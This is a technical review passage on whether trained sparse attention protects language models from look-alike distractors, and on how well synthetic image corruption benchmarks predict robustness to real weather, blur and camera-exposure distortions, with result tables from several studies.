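Developers of language models with trained sparse attention mostly test whether it matches dense attention. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large language model from China, finds that a version using DeepSeek's sparse attention performs about as well as a dense one at finding facts and answering questions in texts of 128,000 tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that a billion-parameter model using only about 0.4% of its attention connections found a hidden fact 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the dense version. These results are evidence that sparse attention is efficient, but they don't show that it helps models ignore distractors.

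Many of the usual tests are also too easy to reveal a difference. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that most RULER tasks don't distinguish between sparse methods even at 512,000 tokens. Other work measures how well dense models tolerate sparsity imposed after training, and *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) finds that larger models tolerate it better.

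Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative test in *DashAttention*. Their method divides the text into chunks, uses entmax to choose a variable number of them for each query, and applies softmax inside the chosen chunks. They continued training existing dense models on 16,000-token texts, using dense attention, DashAttention, or one of two methods that select a fixed number of chunks (NSA and InfLLMv2). Each sparse method skipped about 75% of the text. The table gives results for 8-billion-parameter models on four RULER tasks. In the last two, the text consists entirely of facts in the same format as the one the model must find.

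| Attention | Repeated filler (%) | Essays with a few look-alikes (%) | Only look-alikes (%) | Only look-alikes, with long codes (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dense | 100 | 98 | 100 | 96 |
| NSA | 100 | 60 | 34 | 12 |
| InfLLMv2 | 100 | 98 | 82 | 52 |
| DashAttention | 100 | 98 | 96 | 86 |

Every method ignored the repeated filler perfectly. With look-alikes, dense attention was the most accurate, and it also led on the last two tasks in the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The comparison favours dense attention somewhat, because all the models started with it. But if zero attention weights protected a model from hard distractors, the sparse models should have done better on these tasks, and they did worse. A likely reason is that a short summary of a chunk doesn't contain enough detail to tell one long code from another, so the model may discard the right chunk before attending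 to its individual tokens.

DashAttention's advantage over the other sparse methods suggests that a flexible cutoff is safer than a fixed one. It was also 1.3 to 2 times as fast as dense attention at this level of sparsity. Sparse attention did better than dense attention on some other tasks. The smallest DashAttention model scored 46.0% at tracking variables through a text, compared with 17.6% for the dense one, but the gap nearly closed at 8 billion parameters (60.0% against 58.4%).

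Huang and colleagues also tested the models trained with DashAttention using dense attention. At all three sizes, these models had higher average accuracy on RULER than the models trained with dense attention. At 8 billion parameters, the DashAttention-trained model scored 86.7% with dense attention and 83.6% with sparse attention, while the model trained with dense attention scored 85.3%. As in the early translation experiments with top-k attention, training with sparsity seems to have helped the model more than skipping text at test time.

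## Do results on synthetic corruptions carry over to real distortions?

Corruption added by a program may represent a wet lens or a dark street as poorly as repeated filler represents the misleading passages that a search engine returns. Most tests of attention on corrupted images use ImageNet-C or a similar dataset. Researchers have argued since 2020 about how much they can learn from such tests about captured distortions, which are already present when the camera records the picture. Methods that do better on synthetic corruption often do better on captured distortions too, but usually by less, and not for every kind of distortion.

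### Two answers from 2020

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found little evidence that robustness carries over from synthetic to natural distribution shifts. They call a shift synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness, and natural if the images are unmodified. Effective robustness on synthetic corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24, as mentioned earlier). For adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05. Training on much more data helped most on natural shifts, but the benefit was small. In the best case, the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

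Their natural tests were ImageNetV2, objects in unusual settings, neighbouring video frames and ImageNet-A. None of these isolates fog, blur or sensor noise. On ImageNetV2, clean accuracy also accounts for almost all the differences between ordinary models, so little variation is left to predict. The highest effective robustness among the more accurate models was only about 2 points, so chance could account for much of the remaining variation.

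Hendrycks and colleagues replied by testing one real corruption, blur. They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes, which they called Real Blurry Images. The table compares errors on these photographs with average errors on ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur.

| Change to ResNet-50 | Error on synthetic blur (%) | Error on real blur (%) |
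|---|---:|---:|
| None | 65 | 58.7 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 59 | 54.8 |
| CBAM attention module | 62 | 56.5 |
| Training with speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 |
| Training with artistic styles | 61 | 56.7 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 45 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 |

Every change that reduced errors on synthetic blur also reduced them on real blur, but the improvements were much smaller on real blur. Adversarial training increased both. Combining AugMix with DeepAugment, which trains on images passed through a deliberately disrupted image-processing network, reduced error by 20 points on synthetic blur and 7 on real blur. A straight line fitted to the table's results, excluding adversarial training, gives a reduction of about a third of a point on real blur for each point on synthetic blur. The exact ratio means little because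 the two sets differ in their classes and difficulty, but expecting the full gain to carry over would be a mistake.

The same paper found that training with altered images hardly helped on some shifts. A network trained on North American shopfronts misclassified 27.2% of new images from the same region and 56.7% of French ones. With each of four kinds of altered training images, the French error stayed between 55.4% and 59.3%. The original network's error rose only to 28.6% on images from an older camera.

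The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues also found that AugMix with DeepAugment had 11.2 points of effective robustness on the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues have good evidence that an average over synthetic corruptions is not a general measure of robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues make the narrower claim that synthetic blur predicts real blur, and their evidence for it is also good.

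### Choosing corruptions that predict more

Some synthetic corruptions might predict natural shifts better than others. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for a better selection among 40 candidates. They first measured how much training on one corruption helps with another. Take a network $m_1$ trained on corruption $c_1$, a network $m_2$ trained on $c_2$, and a network $m_0$ trained only on clean images. If $R_c^m$ is the relative accuracy of network $m$ on corruption $c$, the overlap between the two corruptions is

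$$O = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1} - R_{c_2}^{m_0}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2} - R_{c_2}^{m_0}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2} - R_{c_1}^{m_0}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1} - R_{c_1}^{m_0}}\right)\right\}.$$

Suppose training on $c_2$ raises relative accuracy on $c_2$ by 20 points, and training on $c_1$ raises it by 10. The first fraction is then 0.5. If the second fraction is 0.3, the overlap is 0.4.

When grouped by their overlaps, the corruptions formed six categories, including blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. Across 21 models, robustness to one corruption and robustness to another had an average correlation of 0.67 if both were in the same category and 0.10 if they were not. A benchmark with many similar corruptions therefore counts the same weakness several times.

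Laugros and colleagues then built benchmarks with three corruptions from each category. Averaged over five natural shifts, the correlation between synthetic and natural robustness was 0.748 for these benchmarks, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C and 0.650 for ImageNet-P. The modest improvement came from ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and a set of sketches. On ImageNetV2, the new benchmarks had a lower correlation than ImageNet-C (0.785 against 0.857).

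That 0.857 is much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found between the same kinds of test, probably in large part because the two studies used different measures. Laugros and colleagues used the plain fall in accuracy, while Taori and colleagues first removed the part that clean accuracy predicts. The falls on two tests can correlate just because better models lose less on both, and the 21 models ranged from a small ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101 pretrained on extra data. None of the five natural tests consists of captured weather or noise, so the study also doesn't show whether robustness to synthetic fog predicts robustness to real fog.

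### Synthetic and real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for segmentation in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested 26 combinations of segmentation method and network, all trained on Cityscapes street scenes. One test used Cityscapes images with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, and the other used ACDC's real photographs of similar scenes at night and in bad weather. The table shows how closely the models' scores on the two tests agreed.

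| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---:|
| Average of 15 corruptions | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare models without photographing bad weather. The results support this for a rough overall ranking, but not for fog or night. Scores on synthetic fog explain only about 12% of the variation in scores on real fog (0.349 squared). The brightness corruption is an odd substitute for night because it makes images lighter.

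Synthetic corruptions don't seem to need to look realistic to predict scores on real distortions. Synthetic snow looks different from the real snow in ACDC, yet it had the highest correlation. Synthetic frost, which overlays a semi-transparent photograph of frost, predicted scores on real fog better than synthetic fog did. These results could be partly due to chance. Even if the 26 models were independent, a correlation of 0.349 would be compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.65, and many of the models share components.

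The study also used a worst-case measure. For a model $f$, it is the lowest segmentation score on any of the corruptions $C$ at severity $s$:

$$\text{GAM}_s(f) = \min_{c \in C}\ \text{mIoU}(f, c, s)$$

mIoU is the usual overlap score, averaged over classes. A model that scores 60% on 14 of 15 corruptions and 15% on the other has an average of 57% but a worst case of 15%. The worst-case score correlated slightly more strongly with ACDC than the average did. The two measures agreed closely with each other, so this small difference is weak evidence for preferring either.

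All the synthetic images had severity 3, because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong for this kind of task. That is reasonable for a single test, but it leaves open whether the correlations would hold for light mist or very dense fog. The correlations are also not adjusted for clean accuracy, although the models range from UNet, from 2015, to networks from 2023, and better networks will tend to do better on both tests.

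### Photographing the test images again

Real weather datasets usually change the scene along with the weather. To avoid this, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, photographed existing images under controlled conditions. In a dark room, they displayed 2,000 pictures from a 200-class subset of ImageNet on a large screen, with two ceiling lamps on or off. They varied the camera's ISO (how strongly it amplifies the signal), shutter speed (how long it collects light) and aperture (how wide the lens opens). The dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. They photographed each of the 1,000 test pictures with 27 manual settings and five automatic exposures under each lighting condition.

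Across the test set's manual settings, ISO varies by a factor of 64, shutter speed by a factor of 250, and the light admitted by the aperture by a factor of about 10. The brightest setting therefore gives a signal about 160,000 times as strong as the darkest, unless the sensor saturates. As a result, some photographs are unrecognisable, and an average over all 27 settings reflects much harsher conditions than ordinary photography.

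A screen also emits its own light, so room lighting affects it less than it affects most objects. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a second dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, with targets that don't emit light. It has 192,000 photographs based on 1,000 pictures, with six lighting settings and the same 27 camera settings as the first test set. The table gives accuracies in per cent, where "manual" is the average over the 27 camera settings.

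| Model | Original pictures | Screen, automatic | Screen, manual | Non-luminous, automatic | Non-luminous, manual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment | 87.0 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 36.2 | 23.6 |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 30.8 | 18.5 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 45.5 | 29.3 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 35.3 |

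Automatic exposure did worse than the average manual setting for the first three models when the camera photographed a screen, but better for all five when it photographed non-luminous targets. One possible reason is that the camera overexposed a bright screen in a dark room. The two datasets also rank some models differently. SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, beat the ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment on the screen but lost to it on the non-luminous targets, so no single ranking from a synthetic benchmark can match both.

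The augmented ResNet-50 did much better than the ordinary one on both datasets, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues. However, it was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so the augmentation may not explain the whole improvement. A more controlled experiment in the 2024 paper gave the opposite result. It started from the same ResNet-50 and changed only the images used for fine-tuning. Accuracies are again in per cent, and all three tests use the same source pictures.

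| Fine-tuning images | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crops and flips | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Plus simple colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Plus AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Crops and flips, half of them captured photographs | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES were about equally hard for the first network, yet adding AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C and lowered it by 1.3 points on ImageNet-ES. Fine-tuning on captured photographs helped a lot on ImageNet-ES but only slightly on ImageNet-C. The fine-tuning set was small, so full training with AugMix and DeepAugment might carry over better. Even so, the experiment shows that a clear gain on ImageNet-C can come with a small loss on real camera photographs.

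Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on a CLIP model with a vision transformer in *Measurement Plasticity*. Its accuracy was 87.6% on the original pictures, 49.0% on automatically exposed photographs of the screen and 37.7% on those of the non-luminous targets. Methods that adapt the model to each test image raised the screen figure to between 53% and 58%. Adding digital changes in brightness and colour to imitate different exposures made all of these methods less accurate on the screen photographs, in some cases considerably. Taking a vote among the best of 27 real exposures raised accuracy to 87.9% on the screen and 67.3% on the non-luminous targets. No later step, including a better choice of attention weights, can recover detail that the sensor never recorded.

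### What a program leaves out

One reason for the gap is that real fog reduces contrast before the sensor adds noise, while synthetic fog is added to the finished photograph. Suppose an object differs from its background by 40 brightness levels and the sensor adds noise of about 5 levels. If real fog cuts the difference to 10 levels, the signal is only twice as large as the noise. Synthetic fog reduces the difference and the noise together, so the signal remains eight times as large. A network can largely undo synthetic fog by stretching the contrast, but doing this with real fog would also amplify the noise.

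Synthetic darkening also differs from real night photography. Darkening a photograph on a computer keeps most of its detail, while a camera at night collects less light and so records a noisier signal. The camera may compensate with a longer exposure, which adds motion blur, and with noise-reduction software, which can remove fine texture. Headlights and street lamps add small, very bright areas. Real conditions combine several distortions, whereas ImageNet-C applies one at a time.

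Real distortions also depend on the scene. In the standard physical model of fog, a point at distance $d$ keeps a share

$$t = e^{-\beta d}$$

of its original contrast, where $\beta$ is the density of the fog. If half the contrast is left at 50 metres, a car at 10 metres keeps 87% and one at 200 metres keeps 6%. ImageNet-C's fog does not use distance at all.

Vision transformers can probably rely on the intact parts of a partly damaged image, as the patch experiments by Gu and colleagues suggest. Real fog leaves nearby patches almost intact, so selecting tokens might help more against fog than against noise that covers the whole image. But if the relevant object is a distant pedestrian, the clearest patches show the road, and attention that keeps only the highest scores might discard the patches that show the pedestrian.

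In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) found that modelling depth in image corruptions can change which system looks more robust. They studied monocular SLAM, in which a program works out a camera's path from its video while mapping the surroundings. With simple image corruptions, DPVO had a smaller error than DROID-SLAM in 30 of 43 comparisons. DROID-SLAM did better in all 33 comparisons with corruptions based on depth or the physics of the camera, and in 14 of 15 that combined two effects, such as rain and a change in contrast.

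They then checked the combined corruptions against real drives. DROID-SLAM beat DPVO by 18.0 metres in synthetic rain and by 16.4 on a real rainy drive. The ranking also held for synthetic fog and a real winter drive. Under synthetic lighting changes DROID-SLAM won by 5.5 metres, but on a real evening drive DPVO won by 10.9. Two matches out of three are weak evidence, because random guessing would produce at least two half the time. The real drives also followed different routes from the synthetic ones, and each result comes from a single run. The reversal between simple and depth-based corruptions is the stronger finding because it rests on many more comparisons.

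The severity levels of synthetic corruptions are also a problem, because they don't correspond to fixed amounts of real rain or fog, and a higher level isn't always harder for the system. As depth-based rain went from severity 1 to 5, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 to 87.9 metres. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the rain changed which parts of the image the system could use, and so changed the path it settled on.

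Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, try to make corruption severity more realistic in a crowd-counting benchmark. They keep the contrast and colour of synthetic rain, and the brightness and colour of synthetic snow, within the ranges found in real weather photographs. They also scale motion blur to the typical distance between neighbouring heads, so that it is comparable in sparse and dense crowds. This is a sensible improvement, but the ACDC results suggest that matching a corruption's appearance may not make it a better predictor.

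They also classify their 23 corruptions by cause, following the path from the scene to the stored image. Four groups cover the environment, the lens and motion, the sensor and exposure, and compression and transmission. Two more cover clutter and people hidden from view. Across 26 models, the five most harmful corruptions were distant objects out of focus, which nearly doubled the average counting error, overexposed highlights, haze that thickens with distance, Gaussian noise and lens flare. Overexposed highlights, lens flare and this type of haze have no direct counterpart in ImageNet-C, so a model can score well there without being tested on some important problems.

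### From many models to one change in attention

Even a high correlation across models doesn't establish that a particular change to attention will help in real conditions. Suppose a model's synthetic score is $S = q + u$ and its real score is $R = q + v$, where $q$ is its general quality and $u$ and $v$ are strengths specific to each test. If $q$ has a standard deviation of 10 points across models, and $u$ and $v$ are independent with standard deviations of 5, the correlation is

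$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 5^2} = 0.8,$$

close to the average for ACDC. Now suppose sparse attention raises a model's synthetic score by 2 points. If it improved $q$, the real score also rises by 2 points. If it improved only $u$, the real score doesn't change. The correlation is 0.8 in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

For example, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic brightness changes and Gaussian blur predicted accuracy on newly collected datasets better than robustness to most other corruptions did. Yet models trained with brightness changes or Gaussian blur had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets. In the fine-tuning experiment on ImageNet-ES, too, the change that helped most on ImageNet-C made the network slightly worse on captured photographs.

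A correlation of about 0.76 is also of limited use for judging small differences between models. If scores follow a normal distribution and two models are chosen at random, the one that does better on the synthetic test also does better on the real one about 77% of the time. But if it leads by only 2 points on the synthetic test, and scores on both tests have a standard deviation of 10, this falls to about 57%. Many of the gains reported for attention methods are no larger than 2 points. Testing the same model on captured images with and without the attention method is much more informative.

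Few attention methods have been tested on real distortions. CBAM, which multiplies a convolutional network's features by learned weights, lowered ResNet-50's error on Real Blurry Images from 58.7% to 56.5%, a net gain of 22 correctly classified photographs out of 1,000. Much of that gain may come from a general improvement in accuracy, since CBAM also lowered the error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. CBAM also isn't sparse attention, because it doesn't select some tokens and give the rest zero weight.

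The best evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, whose two remedies for token overfocusing (TAP and ADL) together gained slightly more on the real distortions in ACDC than on synthetic corruptions, so in this case the benefit of changing attention carried over in full. But neither remedy gives tokens zero weight, so the result doesn't show that weights of exactly zero help.

The large vision transformers tested on ImageNet-ES don't fill this gap. SwinV2 restricts attention to windows of nearby patches, which is a form of sparsity, but the windows depend on position, not content. It also differs from the other models in size and training, so its scores don't isolate the effect of the windows.

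The main vision experiments with top-k attention and entmax used clean images, and *SPOT* used ImageNet-C. ImageNet-ES would make a direct test fairly easy, because it contains both the original pictures and camera captures of them. Researchers could train one vision transformer with softmax and another with entmax, then compare how much accuracy each loses at each camera setting.
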